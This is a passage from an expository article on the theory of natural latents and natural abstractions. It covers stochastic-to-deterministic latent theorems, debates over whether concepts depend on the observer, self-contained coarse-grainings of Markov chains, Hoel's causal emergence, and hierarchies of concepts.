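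Many everyday concepts do not fit so neatly. A single atom is not enough to tell whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, but a larger piece of tissue or a fragment of DNA is. Requiring every atom to be enough to identify the dog is too strict, but requiring only that the dog be recognisable with a single atom missing is too lax. Wentworth and Lorell have looked for a condition in between, such as requiring that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough. The obvious version fails because some codes can spread a message over many variables so that any 2% of them are enough to recover it but a smaller share gives no information about it. These codes need variables with an enormous number of possible values, so a version for variables with fewer possible values might still work.

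Natural latents can also be trivial or useless. If two artists draw the same arbitrary pattern of green lines in otherwise unrelated pictures, the pattern is a natural latent of the two, though hardly anyone would want a word for it. One reader took this as evidence that natural latents miss part of what "natural abstraction" should mean. Another replied that the arbitrariness lies in the choice of pictures. If a whole art movement copied the lines and shopkeepers were especially fond of them, someone who saw them on a wall could infer something about the owner. The definition still leaves open which observables are worth comparing.

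Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists can use the theorem to ensure that their concepts carry over into future theories, the way Newtonian gravity remains an approximation within general relativity. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and uses natural latents over them, any new theory that explains how those parts are related must contain the old concepts in some form. Scientists can check whether the old theory meets these conditions without knowing the new one.

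They also suggest that different minds will often use natural latents in practice. A mind that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel would benefit from the smallest mediator, and a mind that cannot rely on any one input would benefit from the largest redundant latent. This is plausible, but it is not part of the theorem. A guarantee that Alice can calculate her concept from Bob's does not mean that Bob ever makes the calculation or that it would be easy.

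### Latents that remain uncertain

The natural latents described so far are deterministic, meaning that each observable almost fixes the latent's value. The original definition was looser. A latent S is a stochastic natural latent if it mediates and if, once either observable is known, the other gives almost no further information about S, so that I(S;X₁|X₂) and I(S;X₂|X₁) are both close to zero. Someone who has seen both observables may still be uncertain about S.

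A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell (∃ means "there exists"), illustrated the two kinds of latent with the temperature of a bathroom, which affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. If both happen over the same range of temperatures, someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from their skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent. Whether the room is cold enough for goose pimples is a deterministic one, because either observation is enough to determine it.

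A stochastic latent can also contain pure noise. If Alice flips a private coin and attaches the result to the block label in the table above, the combination is still a stochastic natural latent. Bob can't know how her coin landed, which complicates any claim that they share a concept. The theorem in *Natural Latents: The Math* needed the extra assumption that the two latents are independent given the observables. With deterministic latents, this assumption is unnecessary and the proofs are shorter.

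Many latents in a probabilistic model are uncertain, so restricting the theory to deterministic ones might exclude most of the concepts that people use. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that it would exclude very little, because wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is almost as good. This is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly, because the probabilities must then fall into blocks like those in the table, and the block label is the deterministic latent. Proving it when the conditions hold only approximately turned out to be very hard.

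### A proof, a flaw and another proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, and in August they announced one of their own. They claimed to have proved that if the stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of at most about 9ε.

Their argument began by resampling the latent. In the bathroom example, this means looking only at the mirror and picking a temperature at random from those the mirror makes likely. The new temperature depends only on the mirror, so it meets one of the two redundancy conditions perfectly. The argument then improved the latent as far as possible and merged its values until the mirror determined it. All of this relied on an earlier result that resampling never makes the other errors much worse.

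Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the earlier result was wrong while trying to tighten its bound. They had numerical counterexamples, which they first dismissed as rounding errors. The proof used an approximation that is accurate only when two probability distributions are close everywhere. When almost all the probability is on a single outcome, resampling can multiply the errors by an arbitrarily large factor. At the end of October, Lorell proved that resampling is safe if the errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, but this did not restore the original theorem.

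Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true, and in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) they looked for the worst case. Two deterministic latents are always available. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂). The constant works well when the observables are almost independent, and the copy works well when they are almost identical.

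The intermediate cases are harder. For two fair coins that disagree about 11% of the time, the constant and the copy each have a total error of half a bit. A stochastic latent can instead take the coins' common value about 95% of the time when they agree and a random value when they disagree. Its total error is about 0.275 bits, so the best deterministic latent has about 1.82 times the error. Harwood and Gillen found no higher ratio among pairs of variables with two or three values each in tens of hours of automated searching. They came close to proving the conjecture for fair coins but had no promising way to prove it in general.

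Lorell published a general proof in August 2026, after spending about a month working on it with AI language models. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem says that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent S, some function D of the observables satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|D) + H(D|X₁) + H(D|X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁;X₂|S) + I(S;X₁|X₂) + I(S;X₂|X₁)].

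The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent D, and the bracket on the right is the total error of the stochastic latent S. C does not depend on the observables or on how many values they have. Lorell's proof works with C = 1771.

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement it proves is what people meant. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and then adapted Lorell's proof to that version. Lorell did not publish the proof in ordinary prose because it is so messy, and as a result it has given people little insight so far into why the theorem is true.

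Other people soon lowered the constant, first to 698 and then to 96. Lorell expected the best constant to be about 1.84 based on his numerical tests, but a later result showed that it must be at least 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed some of the worst cases. The best constant is between 1.948 and 96.

The size of the constant C matters in practice. For two fair coins, either the constant latent or the copy always has a total error of at most half a bit. With C = 1771, the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.0003 bits. The threshold rises to about 0.005 bits with C = 96 and would be a quarter of a bit with C = 2. For now, the theorem settles a question of principle but would seldom be useful for data in which the conditions hold only roughly.

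A computer-checked proof also exists for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number. It covers the strict condition that each observable alone reveals the latent, the weak condition that all but one of them together reveal it, and the conditions in between. One of the people working on these extensions doubted that the problem was especially important to the study of natural abstractions as a whole.

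A stronger version of the theorem is false. It would guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has a redundancy error at most a fixed number of times larger. The AI model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample with two binary variables, a fair coin and a slip of paper that records the result wrongly one time in ten. The stochastic latent reveals the coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. A constant latent mediates slightly worse, with an error of 0.531 bits. Every other function of the coin and the slip has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times that of the stochastic latent. If the stochastic latent revealed the coin only 0.1% of the time, the ratio would be a thousand, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks, so no fixed multiple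 is large enough.

This example does not contradict Lorell's theorem, because the theorem uses the sum of the errors. The constant latent's errors total 0.531 bits, only slightly more than the stochastic latent's 0.530. Versions of the stronger claim that allow a little extra mediation error might also be true.

### Is there always a largest redundant latent?

Many systems have no natural latent, even approximately. Two observers of such a system might still be able to identify everything that both observables reveal. In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a proof that any two observables have a largest redundant latent, one that contains nearly all the information in every other redundant latent. They wanted the largest latent's errors to be at most a small fixed multiple of the errors allowed in the others.

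When redundancy is exact, such a latent always exists. We can find it by drawing a dot for every value of X₁ and every value of X₂, and joining two dots if their values can occur together. The dots form connected groups, and the largest redundant latent is the label of the group. In the table above, the groups are the two blocks. The label is redundant even if X₁ and X₂ are not independent within a group, so the largest redundant latent exists whether or not there is a natural latent.

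The approximate version is false. Let X₁ be a string of n random bits, and let X₂ equal X₁, except that it is blank with a small probability ε. Any single bit of the string is approximately redundant, with an error of ε bits, because it can be read from X₂ unless X₂ is blank. A largest redundant latent would have to contain nearly all the information about every bit.

If the latent keeps the whole string even when X₂ is blank, then X₂ is missing n bits with probability ε, so the error is nε, which grows with the length of the string. If the latent instead goes blank whenever X₂ does, X₁ can't be used to predict when this happens. The resulting uncertainty is much larger than ε when ε is small, and is about 21 times ε for a blank that occurs one time in a million. Compromises between the two also fail, so for any fixed multiple of ε, the error exceeds that multiple for some small enough ε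 and long enough string.

One proposed repair is to let the permitted error grow with the amount of shared information in the latent, since a latent with a thousand shared bits could reasonably have a larger total error than one with a single bit. Nobody has yet proved a theorem of this kind. When a good natural latent exists, it contains nearly everything that each observable reveals on its own, so the counterexample matters only for systems that lack one.

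## Do the abstractions depend on who is looking?

The natural-latent theorem applies to observers who already agree on what they are observing and how to divide it into parts. Alfred Harwood doubts that very different minds would agree on that much. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, he argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are alike. A mind's goals affect which predictions are worth making, its senses determine what it can observe, and its way of dividing up the world affects which latents count as shared.

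### Different goals

Harwood imagines a game on a board of 6 × 6 squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole board and moves a cursor to change the colours of squares. One player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A second player scores a point for each black square in the central 4 × 4 block and each white square in the rim around it. The players are otherwise identical, and neither has enough memory to store a separate rule for every square. Harwood expects the first player to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to develop "middle" and "rim".

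Knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is in the rim or the central block, and vice versa, because the central block takes up four ninths of each half. If the second player could distinguish only the two halves and had to paint each half in one colour, its best strategy would be to paint everything white, which scores 20 points out of 36.

The board is an odd test of the hypothesis, though. Each game starts from a random arrangement, so the squares share no information that a natural latent could capture. A commenter pointed out that the halves and the rim come from the scoring rules, not the board. If both players used the same board, the first would need the concept of a rim to predict what the second would do next.

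Goals can also matter in a world with more structure. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers artificial agents that choose between ways of labelling the states of their world, and prefer the labels they can predict best. Such an agent can prefer a labelling that merges two states requiring different actions over the correct one, and the labels it then produces cannot reveal the mistake. For example, a forager that labels everything it finds "mushroom" will predict its own labels perfectly but will sometimes eat a poisonous one.

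Another critic, in a dialogue with Wentworth, asked why an agent that cares only about the position of one molecule in a gas would need the concept of pressure. Wentworth replied that, because of chaos, even this agent can't predict the position better than the pressure, volume and temperature allow. This shows that these quantities are enough for the agent, but not that it needs all of them. Once the gas has mixed, the molecule is about equally likely to be anywhere in the container, whatever the pressure, so the agent needs only the container's size and shape. It would need the temperature if it cared about the molecule's speed.

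### Different senses

Suppose two identical learners explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to develop the concept "blue". Harwood expects supporters of the hypothesis to attribute this difference to the cameras, but he thinks each such exception leaves them with a weaker claim.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar argument about animals. An animal's Umwelt is the world as that animal perceives it, which depends on what matters to it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor compared with three in people, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Bosch and colleagues regard these differences as adaptations to different ways of life, not as failures to reach a single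 ideal picture of the world.

Wentworth agreed in the dialogue that natural abstractions depend on an observer's senses, but he argued that capable observers can overcome this limit. People cannot see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras to detect it and now use concepts that depend on it. Two observers who keep building instruments may eventually be able to track much the same things. Deafblind people can learn to follow speech through the Tadoma method, in which they rest a hand on the speaker's face. This shows that different senses can lead to the same concept, although these learners have help from people who already use it.

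Some concepts depend on the senses much less than others. As Bosch and colleagues point out, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. The concept "solid object" is therefore a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "blue".

### Different ways of dividing the world

Observers can have the same senses and make the same predictions but disagree about what counts as a part. Imagine pictures that are each a two-by-two grid of coloured squares. The two squares in each row always have the same colour, but the colour of one row is no guide to the colour of the other. Suppose two observers assign the same probability to every picture, but one divides it into left and right halves and the other into top and bottom halves. The first will find a natural latent of 2 bits, the colours of the two rows, while the second will find that the halves share no information.

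Commenters on the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* debated a related problem. Colours that are close together in one standard colour system may be far apart in another, so a concept defined as a cluster of similar things depends on how people measure similarity. Natural latents avoid this problem because relabelling an observable's values does not change how much information it shares with another observable. But regrouping the contents of the observables can change how much information they share, as the four squares show.

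The critic who asked about the single molecule has also argued that people find pressure important partly because people are themselves large-scale patterns. A change in pressure can kill a person, while the position of one electron almost never matters. A mind made of very different patterns might find order in a universe that looks random to us. Encryption is a small example, since some computers can process data while it stays encrypted and looks like noise to anyone without the key.

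### The cost of doing without

Supporters of the hypothesis don't claim that reasoning without natural abstractions is impossible. A reply to Harwood described such reasoning as correct but very demanding, since it might require simulating every particle or collecting an enormous amount of data. Suppose somebody used the word "red" for a random scatter of wavelengths instead of a continuous range. They would need a precise measurement to tell whether a light was red, which is harder to make than a rough one.

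On Harwood's board, a player with plenty of memory could store 36 separate rules. On a board with a million squares it would need a million rules, while "top half black, bottom half white" would be just as short. Limited memory therefore explains why minds use abstractions. But it doesn't explain why they would use halves rather than rims, because the rule for the rim is about equally short. Limited memory can single out a concept only if the world contains a summary that serves many different goals, as a gas does.

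### Do unusual goals require the usual concepts?

Wentworth argues that agents with very different goals often need the same means. He compares their situation to a game whose players find out only near the end how to win. Until then, they should gather resources and information and build tools with many uses. An agent with a strange ultimate goal would need common concepts for the same reason.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that supports part of this argument. It concerns an agent that can pursue many goals, each with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By giving the agent choices between incompatible goals and watching what it does, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

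√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If the agent is perfect and the event has a probability of 50%, the error is at most 10 percentage points when n is 51 and at most 5 points when n is 201. Agents that care only about the next step don't need to know these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world, choose partly at random or have a narrower range of goals.

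However, Richens and colleagues take the list of states as given. Their theorem shows that competent agents must know how the world moves between states, but not that they will group the states the same way. If Harwood's players didn't know the scoring rule in advance, they would have good reason to learn how the cursor works but no reason to prefer halves to rims.

Honeybees dance to show other bees where to find nectar. Supporters of the hypothesis can point out that people have learned the concepts behind these dances, despite being very different from bees. Harwood replies that this took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Wentworth claims that people can pick up almost any natural abstraction if they need it, while Harwood denies that they will do so by default. Even Wentworth's weaker claim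 may be too optimistic, because an unfamiliar concept can depend on many other unfamiliar concepts.

### Useful or unique?

In *Take 5*, Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, distinguishes abstractions that most agents would find useful from vital ones, which some tasks require. A learner that has found one good way to solve a problem has little incentive to look for another, so it may miss many useful abstractions, and its starting point may determine which ones it finds. Steiner suspects that the vital abstractions are very general ones, such as "discrete object", and that "human values" is far too specific to be among them.

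An abstraction can be useful without being unique. Metres, yards and cubits are all useful, but people can convert between them exactly, so they are versions of one concept, distance. Harwood's halves and rims are a problem for the hypothesis because nobody can convert one into the other.

A reply to Steiner proposed defining natural abstractions as those that systems shaped by local selection pressures tend to converge on, a standard between "useful" and "vital". This definition excludes contrived minds that nothing would ever produce. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* instead makes naturalness a matter of degree, depending on how strongly efficient learning algorithms favour a concept overall. Both proposals still require deciding which learners to count.

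*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses evolution to show why that decision matters. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs developed similar shapes because they all had to swim fast, but they also all inherited a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without a spine and look very different. Minds under similar pressures might likewise converge on concepts that depend on some feature those minds share. The essay therefore accepts convergence but doesn't conclude that the shared concepts come mostly from the world's structure. One commenter replied that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, since every mind benefits from predicting well and saving time and memory. The commenter conceded that if minds also had to share other pressures, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it worth caring about.

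### What would count as evidence?

Harwood asked for an abstraction that survives changes in a mind's senses, constraints and goals, and said he could defeat any candidate by altering one of these. Commenters suggested the counting numbers, "empty" and "full". Someone can always design a mind too simple to count, so winning the challenge is only weak evidence against a hypothesis about capable minds. Harwood was more interested in whether a theorem could show that agents cannot achieve their goals without certain abstractions. He also liked researcher Alex Altair's suggestion that small changes to an agent's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in its abstractions might require exponentially different goals.

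A defender of the hypothesis said it would count against the hypothesis if capable systems in the same environment failed to converge on the same abstractions when they had different goals, constraints or selection pressures. So would finding that agents use a continuous range of slightly different concepts instead of a discrete set. But the defender also said that a fully general mind must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment. If that is part of what "general" means, supporters can dismiss any mind without the expected concepts as not general enough. To prevent this, researchers would need to measure generality separately, perhaps by success at many goals, as Richens and colleagues do.

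Bosch and colleagues suggest training artificial systems on much more varied goals and data, including smell and echolocation. If there is one best way to represent the world, the remaining differences between systems should look like random errors. If Bosch and colleagues' own hypothesis is right, systems with similar constraints should cluster together.

### Quine and Goodman

Philosophers discussed similar problems long before the natural-abstraction hypothesis. In 1975 Quine considered a theory of physics in which someone has swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The new theory, as written, contradicts the old one but makes the same predictions, and swapping the words back removes the conflict. He thought the serious cases would be rival theories that no such translation could reconcile.

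The theorem in *Natural Latents* answers part of Quine's problem. Natural latents carry over between theories that make the same predictions and fully explain how the observables are related. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for other kinds of concept, and it assumes that both theories divide the observations in the same way.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle from the 1950s is harder for the hypothesis. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue. "Green" seems simpler because its definition doesn't mention a date. However, someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green". Goodman favored "green" because people have a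 long record of using it in successful predictions, which is a fact about people and not about emeralds.

The natural-latent theorem doesn't resolve this puzzle, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions. If Alice expects future emeralds to be green and Bob expects them to be grue, the theorem doesn't apply to them, even though they have seen the same evidence. A supporter of the hypothesis could answer that "green" is easier to use, because a colour detector can identify green things without knowing the date. This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that the detector will work the same way after the date in the definition of "grue", and Bob could have a grue-like theory of detectors too.

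## Which coarse descriptions of one system can stand on their own?

Observers who agree on a system's detailed states must still choose how much detail to keep. Coarse-graining a description means merging many of its detailed states into one. An engineer can describe a running computer by its voltages, by its zeros and ones, or by its program's variables, and each description is a coarse-graining of the one before. A coarse description is self-contained if someone who knows only that description can predict its future states as well as someone who knows every detail of the system.

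### From voltages to software

The voltage on a wire in a chip varies continuously. Designers treat low voltages as 0 and high ones as 1, and leave a gap between the two ranges. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Gates combine into circuits that add and multiply, and programmers use these operations without knowing how the gates are arranged.

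The description of a computer in zeros and ones is self-contained because logic gates remove small errors. If an input is slightly below the proper voltage for a 1, the gate's output will still be very close to its proper value. Collisions between billiard balls magnify small errors.

Each level's description also holds only under certain conditions. A switching gate passes through voltages that are neither 0 nor 1, so the digital description applies only at the ticks of the chip's clock. A circuit that stores numbers in eight bits can't hold anything above 255, so it computes 200 + 100 as 44. Addition that restarts from zero after 255 predicts this result exactly, while ordinary addition does not.

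In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use software as their model of a self-contained level and ask which natural systems have such levels. When a program runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Most coarse-grainings are not self-contained. For example, the average voltage of a thousand randomly chosen transistors is a coarse description of a chip, but it would be a poor predictor of even its own next value.

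### A test on four states

A small Markov chain shows how to test a level. This one has four states, and each row gives the chances of moving from one state to each of the four:

| From | To a1 | To a2 | To b1 | To b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| b1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| b2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose we merge the states by letter. From a1, the chance that the next letter is also *a* is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and from a2 it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. From either *b* state, the chance of another *b* is also 0.9. The letters therefore form a two-state Markov chain of their own.

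Merging states by number fails because the chance that the next number is 1 is 25% from a1 but 65% from b1. In the long run, someone who knows only that the current number is 1 should put the chance of another 1 at about 47%, which is wrong for both states.

A Markov chain is lumpable for a grouping if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. If X is the current detailed state, Z the current group and Z′ the next group, this means I(X;Z′|Z) = 0 once the chain has reached its stationary distribution. This is the mediation condition, with the current detailed state and the next group as the observables. In the example, the current letter gives 0.53 bits about the next letter, and the full state adds nothing. The current number gives less than 0.0001 bits about the next number, and the full state adds about 0.07 bits.

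A self-contained level only has to contain enough information to predict its own future. The current letter is not enough to predict whether the next state will be a1 or a2, but that distinction doesn't matter for predicting the next letter.

There are 15 ways to group four states, counting the one that merges nothing and the one that merges everything. Five pass the test: those two, the grouping by letter, the one that merges only a1 with a2, and the one that merges only b1 with b2. Neither of the last two is coarser than the other, so even this small system's self-contained levels can't be ranked in a single order from finest to coarsest. They form a lattice, in which any two descriptions have a most detailed description that is coarser than both and a least detailed one that is finer than both.

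### Closure

Rosas and colleagues extend the test to systems whose future depends on more than their current state. Their method has three steps:

1. Group together all the detailed histories that give the same probabilities for the coarse future. These groups contain everything in the detail that matters to the coarse level.
2. Do the same using only coarse histories.
3. Compare the two sets of groups. If they match one to one, the level is causally closed.

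A level is informationally closed if the detailed history adds nothing to the coarse history when predicting the coarse future. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent. The word "causal" is fully justified only if the detailed description leaves out nothing relevant; otherwise, closure is only a claim about prediction.

Another condition, computational closure, uses ε-machines. The ε-machine of a process is the simplest model that predicts its future as well as its past allows. A coarse level is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the detailed system's ε-machine. Every causally closed level that depends only on the current state is also computationally closed, but the reverse is not true.

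For example, suppose that states 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. We get a coarser level by merging 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. If the chain starts with all four states equally likely, the sequence of letters looks like flips of a fair coin. The best model of a fair coin has a single state, and a single state is a coarse-graining of anything, so the level is computationally closed. But it isn't causally closed, because someone who knows the current number can predict the next letter with certainty.

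Rosas and colleagues applied their theory to several standard models:

| System | Detailed description | Self-contained summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in two connected chambers | Which chamber each molecule is in | Number of molecules in one chamber |
| Random walk on a network made of communities | Current node | Current community, or only its size |
| People moving between places, under certain conditions | Where each person is | Number of people in each place |
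| Hopfield network, a simple model of memory | Which neurons are on | Similarity to each stored memory |

In the gas model, each step picks one of the n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend on how many molecules are in the left chamber, not on which ones. With 40 molecules, tracking only the count reduces more than a trillion possible arrangements to 41 values.

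The network has three nested levels: the node, the community and the size of the community. Merging nodes into a community is a step up in the part–whole ordering. The step from community to size groups all communities of the same size, wherever they are in the network, so it is closer to a step in the kind ordering, even though it takes place within one system.

These summaries are exact largely because of how the models are built. For instance, the gas molecules are interchangeable, and so are the nodes within a community. Rosas and colleagues also show that the energy of a model magnet is self-contained, but they assume that swapping any two of its atoms leaves the energy unchanged. That isn't true of the usual model, in which each atom interacts only with its neighbours. They describe lumpability as "the exception and not the rule" and acknowledge that estimating ε-machines from data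 on large systems is difficult. Most real levels probably pass the test only approximately, and one can measure their errors in bits, as with natural latents.

Some levels are also closed even though nobody would want a word for them. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is closed, because no amount of detail helps to predict it. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy counts as a separate level. Rosas and colleagues deal with both problems by grouping levels that have the same ε-machine, and they compare the resulting hierarchy to a blueprint of the system. But other odd levels remain. In the network, if we divided a community into two arbitrary halves and recorded which half the walker is in, this description would usually be closed and have its own ε-machine. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology and computer science, also questions how closure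 relates to the older idea that a higher level brings something new.

### Does a higher level add anything?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure what a coarse level contributes. In 2013, he and two colleagues developed the first version of his theory of causal emergence, which used a quantity called effective information. This is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when the system is set to each of its possible states with equal probability. Hoel (2016) argued that a coarse description can have more effective information than a fully detailed one.

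In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the argument with a system of eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The effective information is about 0.54 bits. If we merge states 1 to 7 into A and call state 8 B, then A and B each lead to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

Aaronson attributed the gain to a change in the starting probabilities. The system starts in state 8 one time in eight in the detailed calculation, and half the time in the coarse one. If the probabilities match, the detailed description can never be less informative, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism misunderstands the theory, and has since argued that to test a light switch, one compares "up"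 with "down" without counting the atoms in each. That is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it means the two calculations describe different experiments, so the extra half a bit doesn't show that the detailed description leaves anything out.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaced effective information with a score based on two properties. Determinism is high when each state has few possible successors, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successors. If C is the current state, E the next one and n the number of states, then

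determinism = 1 − H(E|C)/log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E)/log₂ n

score = determinism − degeneracy.

With equal starting probabilities, the score is simply the effective information divided by log₂ n, the most that n states could have. The four-state chain gives these results:

| Description | Self-contained? | Effective information (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.30 |
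| *a*, b1, b2 | Yes | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| a1, a2, *b* | Yes | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *a*, *b* | Yes | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1, 2 | No | 0 | 0 |

Under the old theory, the letters would show no emergence, because merging by letter reduces the effective information. The new score rises, but only because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. Hoel points out that the new theory allows gains even when the coarse probabilities come directly from the detailed ones, which answers Aaronson's original objection. But the score still depends on dividing by the size of the description. It seems best to read it as a measure of efficiency, because merging by letter loses a little information about the future but halves the description.

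Hoel's first calculations followed one path from fine to coarse. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) compared all possible groupings and defined each one's contribution as how much its score exceeds the best score of any finer grouping below it. In the four-state chain, the letters contribute about 0.2 and the two intermediate levels about 0.03 each. No other way of merging the states contributes anything, so in this chain the levels that contribute are also the self-contained ones.

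Jansma and Hoel's example has five states: a source, two that form a cycle, and two sinks. Only five of its 52 groupings contribute, and the largest contribution comes from the natural division into source, cycle and sinks. In other systems, most of the contribution comes from very coarse levels or from levels close to full detail. The method needs exact transition probabilities, and the number of groupings grows very quickly with the number of states, reaching 4,140 for eight states. The largest networks that Jansma and Hoel studied had 40 states.

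A coarse description can be self-contained without being useful. Hoel gives the example of eight states that never change. Merging them into two groups of four produces a self-contained level but adds nothing, because the score was already at its maximum of 1.

A level can also look useful without being self-contained. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) warned of this problem with the first version of the theory in *Causal Emergence*. Total cholesterol combines two types that may have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type goes up. Hoel's method gives a definite answer by averaging over the possibilities with equal weights, but Eberhardt and Lee consider the equal weights arbitrary. They make the same complaint about an eight-state chain in which the theory merges seven states with different transition probabilities.

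Total cholesterol would fail the lumpability test, because states with the same total lead to different risks of disease. The merger of the seven states passes, because none of them ever leads to the eighth and their differences disappear at the coarse level. Hoel's 2025 theory includes a similar test and discards levels that fail it. Jansma and Hoel dropped this requirement because it made no significant difference to their results. That may be true of their examples, but without the test their method is open to the cholesterol objection. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes another correction to the first version, a requirement that coarse states predict detailed ones to a set accuracy.

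### Layers of nature or local levels?

Textbooks often present levels as layers that run through all of nature. In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam listed six: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Things in each layer are made of things from the layer below, and each layer has its own science.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) describes several problems with this picture. Biologists usually class blood as a tissue, but some of its direct components are molecules such as water and vitamins, which are not parts of its cells. Cognitive neuroscience covers several layers, and many sciences study organisms. Some organisms are single cells, so "organism" and "cell" are not always different levels.

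The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel define levels within one mechanism at a time. Something is at a lower level than a mechanism if it is one of the mechanism's working parts. An animal's memory for places, for example, has four levels: finding its way through a maze, forming a map in the hippocampus, strengthening connections between nerve cells, and the action of particular molecules. Protein folding has different levels. On this view, a step in protein folding can't be ranked as higher or lower than a step in forming a map unless one is part of the other.

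The mathematical work fits this local view better than the six layers. Closure and Hoel's score each apply to one system at a time, and neither requires the levels of different systems to correspond. A description of one system can also be coarse in one place and detailed in another, like the description that merges a1 with a2 but keeps b1 and b2 separate. Similarly, a doctor might treat the heart as a pump while studying the liver cell by cell.

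But local levels need not be arbitrary. The philosopher William Wimsatt described levels as local maxima of regularity and predictability, meaning that things are easier to predict at some scales than at the scales in between. A chip is much easier to describe in terms of whole gates than random collections of transistors, whatever the observer's interests. Cells and molecules also appear in nearly every branch of biology, which explains much of the appeal of the six layers, despite their exceptions.

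## How can many shared concepts be arranged in one hierarchy?

Voltages, zeros and ones, and program variables each describe a whole computer, but most concepts apply to some things and not to others. Everything in a toy shop is a product, most of the products are toys, and a few of the toys are cars. One way to arrange such concepts is to attach each one to the set of things it helps describe and place those with larger sets higher. Sam Eisenstat did this in his theory of condensation (2025). Thane Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) similarly builds hierarchies out of what he calls abstraction factors.

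A small example works for both theories. Let g, a, u₁, u₂ and u₃ be five independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the observables be

X₁ = (g, a, u₁), X₂ = (g, a, u₂), X₃ = (g, u₃).

We could think of X₁ and X₂ as two dogs and X₃ as a cat. All three animals share the bit g, only the dogs share a, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are each a detail of one animal. So g belongs at the top of the hierarchy, a just below it, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ at the bottom.

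### The cost of an answer

Ordinary compression makes the record of everything as short as possible, so reading part of the file often requires unpacking all of it. Condensation instead measures how much someone has to read to answer a particular question.

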